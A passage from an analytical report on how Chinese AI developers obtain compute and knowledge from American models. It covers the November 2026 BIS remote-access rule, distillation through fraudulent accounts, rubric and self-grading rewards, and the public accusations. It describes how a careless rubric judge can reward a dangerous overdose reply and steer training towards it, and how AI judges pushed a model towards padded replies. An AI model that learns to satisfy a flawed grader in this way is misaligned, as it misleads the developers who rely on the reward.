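where $M$ is its memory speed and $F$ its arithmetic speed. With up to 37 attempts at once, memory is the limit on both chips and the H20 is 19% faster. They draw level at 44 attempts. At about 300 or more, arithmetic is the limit on both and the H20 is almost seven times slower. Long reasoning traces help the H20, because for every new token the chip also has to read stored data about the earlier ones.

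R1-Zero made 8,192 attempts per round, only 16 for each of the 512 chips, so H20s might have generated them about as fast as the H800s did. Updating the model and running the reference copy would have taken about 59,000 GPU-hours on H20s instead of 9,000, so the whole run would have needed about 50% more GPU-hours. That would have been inconvenient for DeepSeek but wouldn't have stopped the project.

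The advantage shrinks as a developer's software improves, because efficient generation means working on hundreds of attempts at once. It also shrinks when the model processes long inputs, such as whole files of code or long search results, because the chip processes such text in large blocks, which takes mostly arithmetic.

Splitting the work between different chips creates two problems. First, the generators need new weights often, since Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the updates ran at most eight steps ahead of the generators. For a 671-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, sending each copy of the weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes nine minutes. Second, the two sets of chips have to calculate nearly the same probabilities. The arithmetic change that raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% corrected small differences between the generating and training software,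 and using different chips could well make such differences worse.

### The state of chip controls in December 2026

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it was unclear whether Chinese companies could still rent those chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

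On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other places on a US arms-embargo list. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which would be about 300 GB200s.

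The rule has several other parts that affect training:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.
- Chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if the data centre starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
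- A Chinese company can't easily have someone else do the training, because the rule also covers remote computing used to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which gives online shops and social media companies a reason to keep renting chips, and gives BIS the job of finding out what else they run on them.

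The rule won't have had its full effect yet. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. BIS's legal authority is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS now maintains that existing rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

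The threshold of 750 H100s would allow the best-known examples of teacher-free training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s, which count the same as H100s, and Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model on 320 H200s, both well under the limit. Running 750 H100s all year gives 6.6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. However, the threshold seems to apply to the total a data centre provides to all restricted companies, so two or three Chinese customers could use it up.

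A project on Microsoft's scale uses 8,000 chips, about 27 times the threshold. With 300 of those chips, pretraining alone would take about nine months. If a developer split the generation of attempts among several small data centres, BIS would probably still count the sites together. Separate attempts don't depend on each other, but BIS combines sites that share work as a unified whole, and the generators at each site would receive new weights every few updates.

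So the rule hinders building a bigger base model, and doing very large reinforcement-learning runs on top of it, more than it hinders repeating published work. How much it hinders them depends on how much computing capacity Chinese developers have at home. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China lost the whole quarter and all projects shared the loss equally, each would take a third longer.

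The loss would probably be less evenly spread than that. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. Exporters can't legally ship these chips to China. DePue made the claim on social media, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, the leading developers depend on foreign or smuggled chips more than the national average suggests. Smuggling would also weaken the new rule. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

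### Model outputs as rented computing power

Developers in China can also use American chips by sending questions to an American model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, makes this argument in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A developer with plenty of chips can produce synthetic training data itself, but one that has money and can't get more chips can buy the data from a provider, which runs the model on its own hardware. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up. The buyer also pays only for what it uses, whereas a cluster is a large commitment.

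A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters much the same, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The engineer said the approach appeals to developers short of computing power because one expensive query gets an American model's answer to a hard question, and the Chinese team can then train on that answer as often as it likes.

Model output is cheap to buy. The *SearchSkill* project paid $416 for 102 million tokens from GPT-5.4, or about $4 per million. Lambert estimates that the Claude use Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $4 per million, that would cost $0.6 to $1.6 million, though Claude's prices differ. A developer generating as much text with its own model, at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, would need 42,000 to 111,000 GPU-hours, or three to nine days on 512 chips.

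The estimated extra compute is too small to matter much, but the estimate assumes that the developer's own model writes text as useful as the teacher's. If only one in ten of its attempts is good enough to keep, the developer needs ten times as many GPU-hours. Lambert's colleagues used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, so the lower figures may be optimistic even for ordinary tasks. Closing the interface therefore increases the demand for chips, most of all for a developer with a mediocre model.

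Lambert also gives a reason to expect distillation to matter less over time. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which nobody else sells, and generating them takes most of the compute. Khatri and colleagues found that even a model's own attempts were less useful if they came from a version too many updates old, and another company's model differs much more than that. R1-Zero's attempts took 92,000 GPU-hours, and buying text from another model could not have replaced any of that computation.

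Fine-tuning on purchased traces can still reduce the number of attempts a model needs. A rival can also use a paid frontier model to grade its own model's attempts, but it would have to send every attempt to the provider. A run like R1-Zero's would require 5.3 million requests containing 43 billion tokens. Those requests would cost about $170,000 at $4 per million tokens and would be hard to hide from a provider that watches for them.

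Lambert concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to restrict distillation. The figures support this conclusion for tasks that a rival's model can already solve occasionally, because generating attempts is the main use of computing power there. For tasks that the model almost never solves, buying a few solutions could save the rival more computing power than it can get by renting chips.

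## Abilities whose results cannot be checked automatically

Generating more attempts only helps if the developer can tell which ones are good. A program can check the answer to an equation but not the quality of a letter to a landlord, and much of what people ask chatbots for is more like the letter. A frontier model can both write good letters and judge letters written by others, so a rival cut off from frontier models may lose more on these tasks than in mathematics.

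### From contest answers to advice

Problems with a known answer or a set of tests are the easiest to check, and they cover much more than contest mathematics and programming. *K2-Think* (2025) describes training on nearly 92,000 checkable problems that also include science, logic, simulation and tables of data. Developers can convert other problems into this form. Microsoft AI produced about a third of the problems in its science and mathematics set by rewriting proofs as questions with a definite answer. These questions give the model practice at finding the result, but nobody checks its proof.

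Long tasks with tools are harder. If a model has to rebook a passenger's flights through an airline's database, a program can compare the final state of the database with the correct one, but the model may rarely reach the correct state because errors compound, as in the earlier ten-step example. Over 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises the overall success rate from about one in 190 attempts to more than one in three. A few good demonstrations might be enough to improve the per-step rate that much.

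Writing, advice, research judgment and safe behaviour are the hardest abilities to check. Someone has to decide whether a reply is good, and competent people often disagree. Research judgment is probably the hardest of these, because it can take years to find out whether a question was worth pursuing.

### What a frontier model supplies

For tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically, a teacher model can provide demonstrations for the student to imitate and grade the student's own attempts. It can also cover a wide range of subjects. People ask chatbots about tenancy law, wedding speeches, rashes and broken boilers, and a developer can buy decent answers to a million such requests far faster than it could hire people to write them.

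Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gave the best-known warning about relying on demonstrations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the fine-tuned models' replies about as highly as ChatGPT's, but on tests of factual knowledge and programming the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without the knowledge behind it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

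This is no longer a good guide to reasoning. Students now start from much stronger base models and learn from long worked solutions, and reinforcement learning can then correct what they imitate badly. Style cannot explain the AIME scores of DeepSeek's distilled models. But the 2023 finding about coverage has held up better, and style can still sway people comparing two fluent answers.

### What practice in mathematics does for other abilities

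If practice on checkable problems improved everything else, a rival would hardly need a judge. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers only. These are some of the results:

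| Test | Base model | Imitating a teacher | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
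| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test shown. The copy trained to imitate a teacher's solutions improved at mathematics, science and planning but got worse at the rest, so training on a teacher's solutions in one field can reduce ability in others. Similarly, among more than 20 published models, those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept more of their general ability.

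Some of the damage may be superficial. HaluEval mostly asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected format, which a little more training could probably fix.

The experiment suggests that a rival can train a model heavily on mathematics without a teacher and not lose general ability. It doesn't show that the model gives better advice, because none of the 12 tests measures that. The score on IFEval, which uses a program to check constraints such as word counts, hardly changed. Microsoft AI found that adding science and mathematics problems helped its model with multi-step software and tool tasks, but that adding tool tasks neither helped nor hurt its science and mathematics. In both studies, the gains carried over to other tasks with right answers.

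### How a rubric reward works

For tasks without right answers, the developer can ask a judge model to give each reply a mark out of ten. A rubric reward makes the judgment more specific:

1. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for one particular request and gives each a weight $w_j$.
2. The student writes several replies to the request.
3. The judge decides whether each reply meets each criterion. If it does, $c_j=1$; otherwise, $c_j=0$.
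4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

5. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the student as usual.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the recommended dose in the reference answer is about 150.

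Suppose reply A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Reply B recommends 150, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but shows no working. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for each type of criterion, the two replies would score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
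| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.45** | **0.49** |

The dangerous reply scores only slightly lower. If reply A calls the acidosis "severe" and a careless judge accepts this as meeting the sixth criterion, its reward rises to 0.51 and training favours the overdose. A doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This method avoids fixed weights but relies even more on the judge.

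The student can't learn a distinction that the judge doesn't make, and it also learns any consistent bias the judge has. Microsoft AI found that rubric-based grading by AI judges pushed its model towards longer and more heavily formatted replies, so it had to penalise replies whose length fell outside a normal range. The judge doesn't have to be as capable as the student, though, because checking a reply against written criteria is often easier than writing a good one.

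Rubrics also depend on someone knowing what to ask for. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the judge scores research reports on one criterion at a time, such as whether the report makes a particular comparison, and is told not to give high marks for generic background. That can work well once someone has decided which comparison matters, but deciding that is a large part of research judgment.

### How much a frontier model adds as a grader

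Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and evaluated it on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One overall mark from a judge | 23.9% |
| One overall mark from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
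| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating experts did worst, so having experts only write good answers doesn't seem to be the best use of their expertise. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised the score by 3.9 points. The choice of rubric writer mattered somewhat less. Without reference answers, the score was 34.2% with rubrics by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a rubric, a small Qwen model also judged nearly as well as larger models.

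These results suggest that a rival could do without a frontier model as rubric writer and lose two or three points, and might recover those points by paying doctors for reference answers. However, GPT-4o mini graded the replies in both training and testing, so the students may partly have learned to write replies that this model scores highly.

Developers can also use a frontier model's judgment without querying the model, through published criteria or grading models. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) presents 24 criteria for judging coding agents, which experts developed from patterns that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had identified. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes Auto-J, a grading model trained on GPT-4's judgments. Grading criteria can also come from sources other than a frontier model. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation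 to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a method called QuRL that builds them from web pages.

### Models that grade themselves

A developer can also have the student judge its own work. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that it did this for Kimi K2. For tasks such as writing a research report, the model scores its own replies against rubrics. The same reinforcement-learning system includes tasks with verifiable rewards.

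A model that grades its own output may reward its own faults. If it gives florid prose high scores, training on those scores will make its writing more florid. Developers can partly correct this by comparing the model's scores with the real results on checkable tasks and training it to score more accurately.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports a test of this on text-based crafting tasks, where a program can verify success. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.3% of the time when it wrote and scored its own rubrics, and 73.1% when Kimi, a much stronger outside model, wrote and scored them instead. This difference is within the normal variation between runs. After training on verified outcomes to write better rubrics, the small model reached 74.8%.

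*SWE-Critix* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its grader predicts whether a coding agent's work will pass the tests and gets a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. For 91.3% of the training examples, the researchers had test results but no written reasoning to imitate. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model compares successful and failed runs and proposes criteria that distinguish them. It also replaces criteria that apply to nearly every run, since these don't help tell success from failure.

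All of these critics learn from known outcomes. A critic trained on software tests may well become better at judging other software, but that is little reason to trust it to judge a condolence letter. The direct evidence for self-grading is therefore strongest on long tool tasks, where developers need a critic least because they can check the results automatically.

Another approach does without a judge and uses a reference answer written by a person. The student reasons about the question, and the program then measures how probable the student finds the reference answer after that reasoning. If the answer has $n$ tokens, one possible reward is their average probability:

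$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid \text{question, reasoning, earlier answer tokens})$$

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a bank failure is "depositors withdrew their money". If the model gives the words of that answer an average probability of 60% after one line of reasoning and 20% after another, training favours the first. This method suits short answers to questions in fields such as history or law. It works less well for essays, because an equally good essay might share very little wording with the reference.

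### Paying people instead

Data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit specialists on a large scale to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and American developers train models on the results. A rival that distils an American model gets some of this expertise, usually at a much lower price. But it could also hire specialists itself, and China has plenty of them.

Paying experts to write rubrics doesn't look prohibitively expensive. Gunjal and colleagues' training set needed about 3,500 rubrics. If a doctor took half an hour to write each one and charged $150 an hour, that many would cost about $260,000. Covering many professions would cost much more, and the developer would also have to recruit the experts and check their work.

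A developer can build on human judgments, as Microsoft AI did in its helpfulness and safety training. Several vendors collected ratings from people, and Microsoft trained a version of its own base model to predict them. This reward model takes a group of replies to the same request and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. Its scores are less reliable for replies later in the list, so Microsoft runs it repeatedly, with a different reply first each time. The reward for each reply is its predicted probability of scoring 5 when it comes first.

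Microsoft added AI judges to score qualities such as honesty, style and safety, and ordinary programs to check constraints such as "use fewer than 10 words". For factual questions, a confident correct answer gets the highest reward, declining to answer gets a neutral one, and a confident wrong answer gets the lowest. Microsoft doesn't name the models it used as judges in training, so outsiders can't tell whether any came from another developer.

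Human preferences were a poor guide to safety. In an audit, 87.8% of the replies that broke Microsoft's safety policy got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. Microsoft therefore gives any reply that fails the safety check the lowest possible reward.

To cover a broad range of requests, Microsoft used vendor-written requests, synthetic requests and conversations from Copilot, its consumer chatbot. A rival with its own popular chatbot can also collect ordinary requests from it. The rival would still need good answers, but with reinforcement learning the student model can write those itself if the grading is reliable.

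Raters managed by Surge AI tested the finished model by comparing its replies with those of two Anthropic models on 1,276 tasks in English, including brainstorming, advice, writing and summarising.

| MAI-Thinking-1 against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% |

These are good results for a company's first reasoning model, but the lead over Sonnet is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The lead also came from conciseness and style, since the raters, who could check facts with a search engine, found the two models about equally accurate and complete. On HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 grades replies to medical professionals against doctors' rubrics, Microsoft's model scored 35% and Sonnet 38%. Microsoft ran these comparisons itself, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the results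 make it hard to argue that a developer needs to imitate a frontier model's answers to build a good general assistant.

### Where a teacher is hardest to replace

| Task | Value of a teacher | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, tested code and other problems with known answers | Replaceable | Reinforcement learning with an answer key or tests |
| Long tasks with tools | Helpful, mainly for the first successes | Shorter practice tasks and human demonstrations |
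| Everyday writing and advice | Helpful, mainly for breadth and speed | Human ratings and requests from the developer's own users |
| Specialist advice | Helpful | Rubrics and reference answers from specialists |
| Safe behaviour | Replaceable | The developer's own policy, human testers and safety judges |
| Research judgment | Unclear | Experienced researchers |

None of these tasks clearly requires a teacher model. Some developer had to build each ability first without a stronger model to learn from, and people can supply demonstrations and grades for every task. A teacher mainly saves the developer from organising that work across hundreds of subjects, which matters most for a small company that can pay for model outputs but has few users and no network of specialists.

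A developer may not need a teacher model to train safe behaviour, even though such behaviour calls for a lot of judgment. Each developer has its own policy and has to satisfy its own government, so it may not want to copy another company's refusals. It needs judges that apply its policy consistently, and its own model may be able to do that once people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

Research judgment is the most uncertain case. Experienced researchers are scarce and expensive, so a good teacher model would be especially valuable. But it's hard to verify that a frontier model has good research judgment, and a rival's model trained on its judgments might learn little more than to sound like a good researcher.

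## What is known of the developers accused of distilling

Experiments on small models can't show how much a teacher has contributed to a large commercial one. The only direct evidence comes from the companies accused of distilling American models, including eight in China by September 2026. This evidence is observational, since nobody can compare Moonshot with an otherwise identical company that never used Anthropic's Claude. The accusers hold most of the data and also have a stake in the matter. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented its findings as an argument for the chip export controls it has long supported.

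### Anthropic's counts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
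| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based on network and account data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. This is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests, though outsiders can't check it, but much weaker evidence of what the three companies did with the answers.

Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted help with long tool tasks, while DeepSeek wanted a grader as well as a source of text.

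Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each of their 16.4 million exchanges. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be very reasonable. If he is right, the two companies had enough data to improve their post-training meaningfully.

The estimate depends on what counts as an exchange. Suppose each step of a coding session counts as one, and each request repeats the session so far. A 20-step session that adds 1,000 tokens per step would then total 210,000 tokens, or 10,500 per exchange, but contain only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If all the traffic were like this, 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly fewer than Olmo 3's set.

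Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On his assumptions, they would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is small compared with the other two developers' totals but not with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for R1's entire fine-tuning set. If the exchanges were mostly long worked solutions, they could have mattered. If they were mostly marks out of ten, the token count is irrelevant, and 150,000 marks is few for a large reinforcement-learning run, given that R1-Zero's needed 5.3 million.

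### The counts grew, and so did the list

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts for five of them. They cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
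|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek, the lightest user in February, had the second-highest daily rate in July. Its count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its count for all of February.

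Not all of this traffic was training data. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own. Anthropic said Moonshot also trained on those replies, but a company that answers customers this way would send Claude many requests even if it kept none of the replies.

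Alibaba's exchanges with Claude also served mixed purposes. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba fine-tuned three generations of Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7, on Claude's reasoning. Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and to help with research on model design. A rival could get this engineering help from any good coding assistant. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's exchanges would hold 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone would want for fine-tuning. Either the exchanges were much shorter than he assumed for the other two companies, or Alibaba used only a fraction of them for training.

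OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, made on 30 September, involves much smaller numbers. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes a campaign to obtain hidden reasoning that began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July with up to 16,000 requests, and ended by 28 July. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the busiest days came too late to affect that release. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't establish that everyone involved belonged to one group.

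### The joint advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026) makes the boldest official claim. It alleges that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

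The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason. The summary reports billions of tokens across millions of exchanges for all six companies combined. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company used and the abilities it sought, but give no counts. This evidence supports the claim that the companies distilled a great deal. Showing that distillation was the core of their work would also require comparing it with everything else they did, such as their own reinforcement learning. The agencies publish no such comparison.

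The entry on DeepSeek lists 12 models that the company allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek first built a reasoning model.

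The abilities on that list include legal tasks, creative and occupational writing, coaching, question answering and agentic functions. The advisory separately alleges that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but it names mathematics only in the entry on Moonshot. DeepSeek has denied that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That denial is narrow, and could be true even if DeepSeek used American models for the rest of its post-training. A teacher model reduces the organising work most in subjects like law and writing.

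The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. If they mean the price of the data, the correction is probably small. At the earlier figure of $4 per million tokens, as much text as R1's fine-tuning set would cost about $26,000, and even at 15 times that price, under $400,000. If they mean what the American developers spent to build the teachers, the correction is enormous, but that is a complaint about free-riding, not an estimate of DeepSeek's costs.

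### The Reuters review and the companies' replies

Reuters looked for evidence that didn't come from the accusers. Its November review, published in The Straits Times, covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Chinese researchers wrote these documents, which makes the documents better evidence of what people did than an American company's inference from its logs.

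The examples are modest. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine smaller Qwen models' training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate programming agents.

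The review shows that distillation from American models has become ordinary practice in Chinese industry. It is weaker evidence about flagship reasoning models, because most of the documents concern smaller systems and companies rarely publish the full recipe for a flagship. Reuters also found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but found no instruction to distil American models specifically.

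The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba didn't answer a request from the state-run Global Times in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Moonshot's denial that distillation explains Kimi K3 is one of the few direct replies.

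The Chinese government has been more forthright. China's commerce ministry said the American government's accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Sources told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

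Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three are anonymous and none offered a measurement, so it's hard to give either view much weight.

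### Do heavier users build better models?

DeepSeek was among China's most powerful developers but had by far the fewest recorded exchanges in the February counts. Sokhansanj pointed out in July that this doesn't fit with distillation being the main source of a company's ability, because companies that distilled more should then tend to have better models. He suggested that DeepSeek's distillation may have been close to what every AI company does.

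This comparison is a useful warning against inferring benefit from volume, but it shows little else. If volume and strength were unrelated, the strongest of three companies would still have the lowest count a third of the time. The September figures also make the comparison outdated, since DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's.

The low February count has several possible explanations. DeepSeek may have needed less help because it had already learned to run large-scale reinforcement learning. It may have used other teachers, since Anthropic can count only exchanges with Claude, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. It may have bought conversations from resellers, which would not appear in its own traffic. Anthropic confirms that this trade exists, and Martindale describes it as the harder problem to stop. Or Anthropic may have missed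 some accounts. The later figures make it less convincing that DeepSeek's count was low only because it needed less help, but DeepSeek may also have changed its approach between February and July.

Even complete counts would be hard to interpret. Companies that have fallen behind have more reason to distil, so distillation would be associated with weaker models and look useless. Rich, ambitious companies do more of everything, including distillation, which would make distillation look more effective than it is. Counts also don't measure the quality of the answers collected. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, so a company that knows which 100,000 answers to keep could gain more than one that collects ten million.

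The companies' behaviour shows that they expect some benefit. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But on the earlier estimate, everything Moonshot and MiniMax had taken by February would have cost at most $1.6 million, so even a small expected improvement would have justified the cost.

Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers this year. He argues in Interconnected that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack data, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' users. When he wrote, Anthropic had publicly accused only independent companies.

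That changed soon afterwards. Lawfare describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in China. By September, Alibaba was the heaviest recorded user and Xiaomi was also on the list. Xu had accepted that large companies might distil and claimed only that they needed it less. Xiaomi's low count fits that claim, but Alibaba's doesn't fit it very well. User data may also be a poor substitute for what Claude provides, because records of what people bought or watched contain few examples of a program being debugged over 50 steps.

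Xu's observations about data vendors are more convincing. He reports that China has no equivalent of Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, and that one developer had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. So although China has plenty of specialists, a developer that lost access to its teacher model couldn't immediately buy their work in bulk. Xu expects such an industry to appear once there is demand, because it is easy to enter. He thinks a complete cut-off would be a "temporary setback", but doesn't estimate how long it would last.

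### Has anyone actually lost a teacher?

A natural experiment would avoid some of these problems. If an outside event cut a company off from its teacher model on a known date, researchers could compare the company's progress before and after.

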